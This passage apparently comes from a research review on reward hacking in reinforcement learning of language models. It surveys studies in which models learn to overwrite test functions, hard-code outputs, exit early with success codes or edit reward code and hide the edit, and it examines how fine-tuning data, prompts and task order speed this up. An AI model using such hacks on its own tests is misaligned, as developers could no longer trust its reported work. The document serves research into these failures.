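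After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to hack within about 100 steps. Their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

The researchers also removed the cheating examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. The model, the reward and the length of the hack were the same in both cases, so the difference between almost no hacking and almost constant hacking came from the roughly 190 cheating examples.

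The result does not hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B was given the same examples but almost never hacked, and two smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, counts only two of the six fine-tuned models as hackers.

Another test used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three small models tested began hacking latest with the 5% share. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time with any of these shares, so the share affected only how fast it learned to hack. The two Qwen models also ended up hacking less with the 5% share.

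Llama-3.2-3B was one of the two models that had stayed below 20% after the first fine-tuning set. That set contained about 190 hacks, nearly twice the 100 in the new 5% set. The share of hacks may therefore matter more than their number, although the two experiments also used different amounts of honest data.

The examples may also have affected which hack the models learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was given no examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. Both hacks take only a line or so of code. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison cannot establish that the examples caused the difference.

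It is also unclear whether the examples worked by raising the hack's starting probability or by supplying its components. If each step used 32 problems with eight answers each, a hack in 0.4% of answers would appear about once per step, yet the rate would look like zero on a graph. The fine-tuned models may also have copied o4-mini's habit of cheating when stuck, which would have concentrated their hacks on problems where honest answers rarely earned a competing reward.

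### Teaching hacks through documents and prompts

A model can also learn about a hack from a description. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic relied on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a study of whether models that learn to hack also misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team described the hacks in the prompt in one setting and trained the model on synthetic documents about them in the other. The documents were written to resemble pretraining text and, in some runs, diluted with ordinary text. The team then ran reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models.

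Golechha and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). Their programming tasks allowed three hacks. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early with a code that signals success, or add a configuration file that interferes with the tests.

For the document setting, the team generated about 70,000 articles, blog posts and papers describing these hacks. Models trained on the documents mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. Their behaviour changed much less. When the prompt neither described nor encouraged the hacks, the trained models hacked very rarely and the original models never did.

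The team then ran reinforcement learning in each setting:

| Source of knowledge about the hacks | Olmo 3 models | GPT-OSS models |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Prompt only | Learned to hack in most runs | Learned to hack in most runs |
| Documents and prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The prompt told the models not to use the hacks it described, but they learned to use them anyway. Although the third setting resulted from a configuration error, it shows that the GPT-OSS models could carry out the hacks and learn from the reward. A lack of either ability therefore doesn't explain why they failed with documents alone. The most likely reason is that they tried the hacks too rarely.

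The difference between the two families may not come from pretraining. The Olmo models were trained on the documents before any instruction training, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training process. The experiment also doesn't show how much the documents contributed for Olmo. The team could measure this by training the same models in the same environments with neither documents nor hints.

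### Differences between model families

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* ranks model families differently. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, and others are difficult for current open models. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised for example as an error message.

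The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, with many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the scores from an exploitable checker and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of this gap came from genuine attempts to solve the task that had bugs the exploitable checker's weaker tests missed.

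EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find hacks, each succeeding about 35% of the time when asked. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3's weaker tendency to hack unprompted explains why it learned to hack slowly in reinforcement learning, but had not yet tested this by running the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS.

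None of these families learns to hack fast in every setting:

| Model | Earlier exposure to hacks | Later hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B in *Countdown-Code* | None added | Almost none after reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3-8B in *Countdown-Code* | 1.2% of fine-tuning examples | Peak of 80% to 90% in reinforcement learning |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B, tested by EleutherAI | Hints in the problems | Very slow growth in reinforcement learning |
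| GPT-OSS 20B, tested by EleutherAI | 371 fine-tuning examples | About 25% on new exploits, with no reinforcement learning |
| GPT-OSS 20B, tested by Golechha and colleagues | Synthetic documents | No hacking learned in reinforcement learning |

Learning speed therefore depends on both the strategy and the model, including the model's training history. A claim such as "this hack is easy to learn" is incomplete without specifying which model.

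In a later experiment, EleutherAI again fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploit types and watched others appear. At an intermediate checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, the share was 16.7% of 192. Most of the early exploits looked accidental, as if the model had produced them through its ordinary programming habits. The types that appeared late were generally more complicated, though the pattern was not clear-cut. Intrinsic cost may have delayed the complicated exploits, but they may also have been less familiar to the model.

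### Forward and backward reasoning

All these hacks differ from honest work in several ways at once. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) instead compared two honest strategies and controlled which of them the model had seen. Its problems use an invented arithmetic with 11 numbers. Results wrap around as on a clock, and each problem uses new symbols for the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of steps to a known number. In an inversion problem, it receives the result and must recover the starting number.

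Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which suits evaluation, while backward reasoning starts at the end and undoes them, which suits inversion. Either strategy can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but using the less suitable one requires setting up and solving an equation.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions that used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random mixture. These problems had two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine steps and rewarded only correct final answers. On new problems of this length, accuracy changed as follows:

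| Reasoning in the fine-tuning data | Evaluation problems, before and after reinforcement learning | Inversion problems, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Mixed | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The backward model suggests that inversion was not too complex for a network of this size. The forward model alone could have led to the opposite conclusion, because hundreds of steps of training achieved nothing. All the models started from the same pretrained network, so the text of 2,048 solutions determined which kind of problem looked easy.

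A random guess among 11 numbers is right 9% of the time. The single-strategy models did barely better than that on problems that didn't suit their strategy, so many of their successes must have been lucky guesses. Rewarding a lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it, which may be why training didn't help.

The mixed model in the study also learned at two speeds. It took about 40 steps to learn which strategy to use for which problem, and it continued to make fewer mistakes within each strategy long after that. The researchers call the first process selection and the second improvement. Comparing how fast a model learns a hack and an honest strategy may therefore mean comparing selection, which takes tens of steps, with improvement, which takes hundreds. Overwriting a test function needs little improvement once the model knows how to do it, while solving hard programming problems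 may need a lot.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not see reinforcement learning create a new strategy. When they chained several problems together, reinforcement learning helped only if the fine-tuning data had included short chains, even though the model could already solve the separate parts. Their result comes from one small model and an artificial task, so it does not establish a general limit. They note that another group got models to combine existing skills through reinforcement learning alone.

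### Whether familiarity is a confound or part of the cost

Researchers who want to compare strategies themselves have reason to treat a model's familiarity with them as a confound. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, studied reward hacking in models from late 2024 because newer models had often already been through reinforcement learning, which might interact with the hacking or mask it. Pretraining text raises the same concern. If a model trained on different text would learn two strategies in the opposite order, the order doesn't depend on the strategies alone.

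The fine-tuning experiments showed such reversals. Removing about 190 examples made honest solving prevail over hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and changing the style of 2,048 solutions reversed which arithmetic problems a model could master. Pretraining text can also have lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which measured behaviour rather than learning speed, found that adding more positive text about AI systems to the pretraining data improved models' scores on alignment tests, and that the improvement persisted through later training.

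The opposing view is that familiarity is part of a strategy's cost. A language model's weights already encode Python and the idea of a test, so learning a hack only requires whatever change turns these into the hack. On this view, subtracting familiarity would measure the cost for a network that nobody plans to train.

Excess description length fits this view, because it is smaller for a model that already has a capability than for one that must acquire it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes making accessible behaviours more likely from expanding what a model can do. It adds that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.

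Some training methods even charge for unfamiliarity directly, through the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If this penalty has weight β and a strategy has starting probability p₀, using the strategy every time costs at least

β · ln(1/p₀)

in lost reward. With β = 0.05, the value in *Select and Improve*, a strategy that starts at 0.09% costs about 0.35 points and one that starts at 20% costs about 0.08. These are the initial rates of hacking and correct solving in the Qwen3-4B coding runs. Up to a constant, ln(1/p₀) is also the code length of the strategy's first use. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo 32B learned to hack faster when this penalty was smaller.

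One view concerns how many bits a blank network needs to specify a strategy, and the other concerns how many more a particular pretrained network needs. Suppose an honest strategy takes 5,000 bits to specify from scratch and a hack takes 500. If pretraining has already supplied 4,990 bits of the honest strategy and 400 bits of the hack, the model needs 10 more bits for the honest strategy and 100 more for the hack, which reverses their order.

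A developer forecasting the next training run of an existing model needs to know a strategy's cost relative to that model. The cost relative to an untrained network matters more for claims about networks in general, such as the claim that gaming is inherently simpler than honest work and will appear whatever text a model was trained on.

Reinforcement learning on language models cannot directly measure a strategy's cost for a network without pretraining. Such a network would produce random tokens and almost never write a program that runs, so neither the hack nor the honest solution would appear often enough to earn a reward. Experimenters can vary the pretraining text and check whether networks still learn the strategies in the same order, but every network they compare will have learned from some text.

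The view that familiarity is part of the cost becomes circular if learning speed is the only measure of cost, so it needs a separate measure, such as the number of bits a fixed set of examples requires. The forecasts can also quickly become wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never hacked in Countdown-Code without the cheating examples, and a forecast based on those runs would have been wrong about the same model once its fine-tuning data included those examples.

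## The order of training tasks

Fine-tuning on a few cheating examples changes a model before reinforcement learning starts. The order of tasks within reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because every task after the first goes to a model that earlier tasks have changed. A model can therefore learn a strategy at different speeds in two runs with the same starting model, problems and rewards. Researchers call the order and frequency of training tasks a curriculum, and they mostly study curricula as a way to teach honest skills faster.

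### Early tasks as parts of later ones

An early task can speed up a later one by teaching a component of it. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) analyses a simple network that makes a series of two-way choices and earns a reward only if all of them are correct. An untrained network guesses, so with eight choices it succeeds about once in 256 attempts, and the learning time grows exponentially with the number of choices. The full task combines two such skills, and the network also has to learn how much weight to give each.

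Training each skill separately first helps only if the network starts with the wrong weights. If the network starts with equal weights and the task requires equal weights, then by the researchers' approximate formula, direct training takes about as long as learning the two skills one after the other. If the network instead starts with weights of 0.97 and 0.26 but the task requires 0.26 and 0.97, direct training takes about eight times as long as learning one skill. Learning both skills separately still takes only twice as long as learning one, and combining them adds little time. Both routes lead to the same solution, so the roughly fourfold difference in time doesn't measure what that solution requires of the network.

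Language models can benefit in the same way when a problem is too hard for them to earn any reward at first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes training problems that a model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Over several rounds of a curriculum, the model became able to solve more of these problems, so they began to provide a useful reward. In such studies, "hard" usually means hard for the model being trained. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem with no correct answer in eight attempts is only one that this model is unlikely to solve.

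An easy-to-hard order doesn't always improve the final result. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles. They compared a random order with four others, including hard-to-easy ones, and gave every order the same number of updates. No order had a consistent advantage. For example, Llama-3.2-1B initially solved 4% of word problems with ten quantities to combine, and 94% after GRPO with either a random or an easy-to-hard order.

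A random order also includes easy problems from the start, which may be why it worked so well. GRPO gets no signal from problems that the model always or never solves, so training on a mixed set partly selects for problems of suitable difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) similarly remarks that rewards for final answers become useful when training stays close to what the model can just manage. Mordig and colleagues also note that a curriculum might change how fast a model learns rather than its final performance, but they did not measure speed. Their models also had no loophole to exploit, so the study doesn't show whether order affects which of two strategies a model learns first.

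### Rewarding one strategy before its rival

When two strategies can earn the same reward, the order of tasks can determine which one the model ends up using more. Suppose a model uses strategy A in 1% of its answers, strategy B in another 1%, and neither in the rest. The first tasks reward only A, and training on them continues until the model uses A in 50% of its answers. Later tasks reward A and B equally.

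Under replicator dynamics, two strategies with the same reward stay in the same ratio. When the later tasks begin, A is 99 times as common as B, so A ends up in 99% of answers and B in 1%. If the first tasks had rewarded B instead, B would end up in 99% of answers and A in 1%.

Something similar can happen when the early tasks are merely easy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with easy problems but phasing them out. The paper warns that a model trained on trivial problems for too long can become biased toward simplistic patterns or short answers that work on them, and then fail to learn the harder problems.

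An early experiment on reward hacking deliberately used such a curriculum. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the final test, which was not used in training, a model had access to the code that calculated its reward. After the full curriculum, a model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts and tried to hide the change in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never changed the code in 100,000 attempts.

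The experiment shows that rewarding mild gaming can make more serious gaming more frequent, which could greatly shorten later learning. With 256 answers per step, as in the Qwen3-4B coding runs, a strategy with a rate of 45 in 32,768 would appear about once every three steps. A strategy that never appears in 100,000 attempts probably has a rate below 0.003%, so it would appear at most about once every 130 steps.

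But the experiment reveals little about intrinsic cost. Denison's team did not train the models on the final task, so it measured how often a strategy appeared rather than how fast a model learned it. A model that had completed more stages had also received more training in gaming, so the experiment does not separate the effect of order from the effect of quantity. The gaming also became more serious with each stage, but not necessarily more complex, since changing a reward function may take a single line of code.

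Gaming can also spread between tasks in both directions. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training it to be sycophantic raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. In a curriculum that trained both strategies, the second would therefore start at a higher rate, and the order could change which one the model appeared to learn faster.

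### Hard problems and weak competition

Task order also determines when honest answers compete with a hack. When one answer in a group of 16 is a successful hack, its GRPO advantage is about 0.5 on an easy problem where 12 honest answers also succeed, but about 3.9 on a hard problem where no honest answer does. If the hard problems all come late in training, these large updates come close together, with few honest successes in between.

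Deng and colleagues studied the effect of order directly in SimHack, their project to predict when a model will start hacking. They collected 325 GRPO runs with the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, covering 33 training set-ups that differed in model size, problem order, number of answers per problem and other settings. The runs produced more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

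Most of the runs used 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems with the same test-overwriting loophole as the earlier Qwen3-4B runs. A smaller set of runs used a loophole called Lazy, in which the prompt shows some example tests and asks for the most minimalist code that passes them. An answer counts as a hack if it passes every example and fails every other test, which can happen if the code just stores the expected outputs.

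In both cases, passing the weaker check earns the same reward as solving the problem. In the main set, an answer that solves the problem still counts as a hack if it also defines a test function that would accept wrong solutions.

In one comparison, the model that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach onset, when at least half of its answers were hacks. Starting frequency may still matter, because two starting models can also differ in how often they solve the problems and in how readily a hack spreads from one problem to the next. Onset came sooner when the researchers increased the number of answers per problem from 16 to 32 or 64, probably because the model found the hack sooner.

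### How hacking spreads between problems

To predict these differences, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks behaviour instead of the network's weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of three kinds of answer: correct, hacking and other. A simulated training step works as follows:

1. The simulator draws answers to the problems scheduled for that step.
2. It compares their rewards within each group, much as GRPO does.
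3. It updates the chances of correct and hacking answers on every problem, including those outside the current batch.

The third step lets hacking spread between problems. Each combination of a problem and a behaviour has one set of numbers for how strongly it influences other problems and another for how strongly it responds to them. Part of the update amplifies or reduces the changes training has already made to a problem's probabilities, and the rest adds a new change. The researchers estimate all these numbers from real training runs.

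They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset in eight set-ups with the larger one. Its average error was 11.3%, about half the error of a prediction from five real runs of the same set-up. Both averages include a set-up with a lower learning rate where both methods had exactly zero error, probably because most of its runs never reached onset and such runs are counted as reaching it at the last step. Without that set-up, the average errors are about 13% for the simulator and 27% for the real runs.

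The Lazy runs show why it matters that hacking can spread between problems. Many early answers were honest but faulty attempts that passed the examples. Few clearly hard-coded the outputs, yet hard-coding became dominant. The simulator ranked one problem, about colouring a grid, as the strongest source of hacking on other problems. The sample hack for it returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. If a problem like this comes early in training, the model has more time to carry hard-coding over to other problems.

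The simulator cannot show why a hack spreads easily, because it has no separate term for complexity. The hack might be short, the model might have learned it in pretraining, or the problems might resemble one another, and each of these would affect the same fitted numbers.

### Eight orders of the same problems

Deng and colleagues then compared eight ways of ordering the problems. Four were baselines: random order, most hack-prone first, most hack-prone last, and easiest first. They also designed other orders by hand, used the simulator to select four that should delay hacking, and tested these in real training.

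On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later with the four selected orders than with the four baselines. Just before onset, the model's rate of correct, hack-free answers was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The model, the hack and the reward for each answer were the same throughout, so the hack's intrinsic cost cannot have changed. Judged by learning speed alone, however, the hack would seem about twice as hard to learn under the selected orders.

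The researchers do not describe the four selected orders, so it is unclear which feature delayed hacking. They report that the easy-first order, a common choice in reinforcement learning, led to hacking earlier than many of the alternatives. They tentatively suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, where correct answers are too rare to compete with the hack.

That explanation is incomplete. In a random order, hard problems reinforce the hack from the first step, so postponing them should slow hacking at first. The measure of onset may explain part of the result, because it counts only answers to the problems scheduled at each step. Suppose a model hacks in 20% of its answers to easy problems and 60% of its answers to hard ones. Its hacking rate would be 40% on an even mixture, which is below the threshold, and 60% on a batch of hard problems, which is above it. The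 same model would therefore have reached onset under one order but not the other.

Testing the model on a fixed set of problems at regular intervals would distinguish changes in the model from changes in the batch. It would also help to know how much individual runs vary, since task order seems to affect this variation. When the most hack-prone problems came last, the median of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 45% on average, compared with 9% for the easy-first order.

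### A rule and its exceptions

Supervised learning allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the order of examples while keeping their number and labels the same. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of eight bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in three features, such as wing shape. One feature was enough to classify six of the bugs correctly, but the other two bugs were exceptions with the opposite label.

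Each participant had 240 practice trials with feedback, 60 of them on exceptions. In one group, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block of trials to half in the last. In another it fell from half to zero, and in the third it stayed at a quarter. The researchers also trained a small network on each participant's sequence of trials, then tested how people and networks classified all eight bugs.

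| Order of training | People who learned the rule and the exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions increase | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions decrease | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The complete solution has the same description in every row, so its complexity cannot explain these differences. The number of examples was also the same, so it cannot explain them either.

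Some of the effect came from forgetting, because when exceptions came early and then stopped, the networks partly lost what they had learned about them. The researchers therefore retrained every network at the end with the same balanced block of 48 trials. After this, the harm from decreasing exceptions disappeared, and the benefit from increasing them shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on the exceptions. A difference between two orders can therefore depend partly on when the experimenter measures it.

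Learners often pick up a simple rule first, but this also depended on the share of exceptions. With a constant quarter of exceptions, the networks typically passed 60% accuracy on the rule-following bugs after 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144. By the third block, nearly half of the people were following the rule alone. Among people who started with half exceptions, only 1.4% followed the rule alone in the first block. The rule is the same length in every group, but with half exceptions it gives the right answer only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

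The researchers think that introducing exceptions gradually helps learners escape an overly simple solution. In a network, early training on the rule compresses the internal representation, so it barely encodes the features needed for the exceptions. A second experiment, with 1,027 people and a matching network for each, tested this by adding a different sorting task beforehand. Some learners practised a rule based on one feature, and others an exclusive-or of two features.

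Increasing the exceptions gradually improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature task, but by only 1.8 points after the exclusive-or task. People showed a similar difference. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the networks' hidden layer, so that earlier practice could not alter the representation, the gradual order helped equally after either task. How much a curriculum speeds up learning therefore depends on what the learner practised beforehand.

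### Training the harder feature first

If order has such large effects, simple strategies might appear to have an advantage only because networks usually learn them first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by reversing the usual order. They trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. By the end of training, the networks reported both features perfectly on new examples.

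The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one, although the network needed both equally for its answers. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more of the variation.

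This suggests that order is only part of the explanation. The remaining gap might come from the measure. A network can compute the hard feature through different intermediate combinations of the four inputs, and a measure that counts only the final odd-or-even result misses these combinations. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight lead. In networks that had learned both features together, the gap stayed large. The gap seems to come from learning order combined with the greater number of ways to represent a hard feature.

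The experiment measures how strongly a network represents a feature rather than how fast the network learns it. It also doesn't show why the easy feature is easy. The easy feature has a shorter description, since choosing one input out of 32 takes 5 bits and choosing four takes about 15. It is easier for gradient descent to find, for the same reason that a vote among inputs is easier to find than a parity. Finally, a linear readout of the last hidden layer recovers the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even before training, and training the hard feature first does not remove this advantage.

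## Matching reward and starting probability in an experiment

Starting probability, reward, pretraining and task order can each make a model learn one strategy sooner than another. To find out whether intrinsic cost matters as well, an experimenter can make an honest and a gaming strategy equal in those respects and see whether one still spreads faster. Such a matched comparison takes seven steps, each aimed at a rival explanation:

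| Step | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. Define each strategy with a detector, a fixed rule for labelling answers | The labels favoured one strategy |
| 2. Measure both starting probabilities on every prompt | One strategy had an unnoticed head start |
| 3. Equalise the starting probabilities | One strategy had a known head start |
| 4. Give both strategies the same distribution of rewards | One strategy paid more, or paid more reliably |
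| 5. Randomise the order of the tasks | The order suited one strategy |
| 6. Reward one strategy at a time, then swap | The strategies competed with each other |
| 7. Repeat with many random seeds and with models that had different pretraining | Chance, or familiarity from one body of text |

Whatever difference in speed remains is the residual speed difference. Each step can fail, and the third is the hardest to get right.

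### What the detector counts

The detector should count failed attempts for both strategies or for neither. Deng and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it defines a test function that accepts a placeholder solution, rejects a correct reference solution or checks less than the real tests do. They therefore count an attempted hack even if it fails, but put a failed attempt at honest solving in a third category, "other". That suits their aim of predicting when hacking takes over, but it would favour the hack in a comparison of learning speeds.

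Detection errors distort a strategy's measured rate most when the strategy is rare. Suppose 0.09% of answers are hacks, as at the start of the Qwen3-4B coding runs, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flagged answers would not be hacks. Many of the apparent hacks in EleutherAI's reinforcement-learning runs were genuine attempts with bugs. Checking a sample of labels by hand helps, provided the experimenter does it both at the start and late in training, because a strategy can change form as it spreads.

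### Starting rates on each prompt

Before training, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to every problem for the test-overwriting loophole and 256 for the Lazy one. Even a sample of 1,024 would miss a hack with a probability of 0.09% about 40% of the time, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

The experimenter also has to sample the same way as in training. In these runs, the sampler kept only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to make up 95% of the probability. If a hack has to begin with a token outside that set, the model never produces it in training, even though the network gives it a probability above zero.

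Two strategies can have the same average starting probability but different probabilities on individual prompts. Suppose strategy A appears in 5% of answers to every prompt, while strategy B appears in half the answers to one prompt in ten and in none elsewhere. Both average 5%. With 16 answers per prompt, A appears at least once on 56% of prompts and B on only 10%. Under the softmax gradient, a strategy's score rises in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability on a given prompt. This averages 0.0475 for A and 0.025 for B, so A's score initially rises almost twice as fast. The starting probabilities should therefore match on each prompt.

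### Choosing prompts, adding instructions or fine-tuning

The least intrusive way to equalise the rates is to keep only prompts on which they are already equal, which leaves the model unchanged. But the remaining prompts may be unusual. Qwen3-4B solved about a fifth of its coding problems and almost never hacked, so the two rates would match mainly on problems it could hardly ever solve. The experiment would then compare a two-line hack with honest solutions to the hardest problems in the set.

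Choosing prompts by their measured hacking rate also selects some that scored high by chance. If the true hacking rate were 0.1% on all 992 problems, 1,024 samples of each would show three or more hacks on about 84 of them. An experimenter looking for prompts with a hacking rate near 0.3% would choose those 84, and their measured rates would fall back to 0.1% as soon as training began. Sampling the chosen prompts again would reveal the mistake.

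Instructions in the prompt can shift the rates without changing the model's weights, but not reliably. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With the original prompt, hacking occurred in 80% of attempts. Asking the model not to cheat made no difference, and asking it not to reward hack lowered the rate to 70%. Asking it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%. All the figures are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts per prompt, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

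An instruction that does work has to stay in the prompt throughout training, or the rates drift back, so the experiment measures how fast the model learns the strategy with that instruction present. Golechha and colleagues also found that how a model learned about a hack affected the outcome. They saw the most egregious misbehaviour after training with descriptions of the hack in the prompt, but higher overall rates of misalignment in some runs with synthetic documents.

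Supervised fine-tuning on a small mix of examples gives finer control. The experimenter can add examples of whichever strategy is rarer until both appear in, say, 5% of answers to each kind of prompt. But fine-tuning may teach the strategy as well as make it more frequent. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others, most of the improvement was on exploits the models could already find when asked to look. One exception was an exploit that replaces the checker's comparison functions with fakes. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning, although the examples did not include it.

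Fine-tuning can also narrow a strategy to one version. *Countdown-Code* suggests this happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose hacks collapsed into a single stereotyped response. A 5% rate may grow faster if it comes from one repeated answer than if it is spread over many variants, because every success then reinforces the same text.

If the gaming strategy needs 20 fine-tuning examples to reach a starting probability of 5% and the honest one needs 400, much of the learning has happened before measurement begins. The experimenter should report those numbers next to the learning times. Where possible, it also helps to match once by choosing prompts and once by fine-tuning, because the two methods fail in different ways and a result that appears under both is more credible.

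### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Counting becomes impractical when a strategy is very rare. Estimating its rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 occurrences. At a rate of 0.09%, that means sampling about 111,000 answers, more than twice as many as in a whole Qwen3-4B coding run.

Importance sampling is a standard method for rarer events. The experimenter draws samples from a distribution Q in which the event is common, then weights each sample by how likely it was under the original distribution P:

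rate ≈ average of (1 for a hack, 0 otherwise) × P(y) / Q(y)

Here y is the part of the answer that came from Q, such as its opening words. If an opening is 1,000 times as likely under Q as under P, each hack that follows it counts as a thousandth of a hack.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the method on transformers with one to four layers. They picked output tokens that a model produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, then searched for inputs that triggered them. The estimate is correct on average in principle, but it is zero if the search finds no such input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that this often happens for the rarest outputs. Another method, which extrapolates from the network's internal activations, avoids estimates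 of zero but tends to overestimate the probability.

EleutherAI (2026) applied importance sampling to reward hacking in its later fine-tuning experiment with GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then let it write its own reasoning. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study, which completed the answer. To check the estimates, they also sampled answers without a supplied opening, usually 64 per problem.

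| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

According to EleutherAI, the estimates up to checkpoint 15 were two to five orders of magnitude too low. (For checkpoint 6, the published rates differ by a factor of about 60 but the published ratio implies about 600, so one of these figures must be wrong.) The estimates fell at least a hundredfold between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the measured rate rose. The later estimate of 140% is impossible for a rate, and presumably comes from a few samples with very large weights.

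The early failures occurred because the supplied openings steered the model towards deliberate exploitation, while most early exploits arose by accident from ordinary reasoning. Suppose a model starts to think about cheating in 0.001% of answers and hacks in half of those, and also hacks in 0.03% of the remaining answers. The true rate is about 0.0305%. Sampling only from the cheating openings would give an estimate of 0.0005%, which is 61 times too low, however many samples were drawn.

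Errors of this size make the method unsuitable for matching. An experimenter who used the checkpoint 15 estimate to find an equally rare honest strategy would choose one about 90,000 times too rare. The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more informative, and perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and the task was mostly to tell a model trained on exploits from models trained on something else. For a matched comparison, it is safer to fine-tune until each strategy's probability is a few percent, which is high enough to measure by counting, and accept the risk that the fine-tuning teaches the strategies.

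### Equal rates and unequal readiness

Two strategies can appear equally often and still respond differently to the same training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of readiness to hack before hacking became common. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose incomplete tests could be exploited in three ways.

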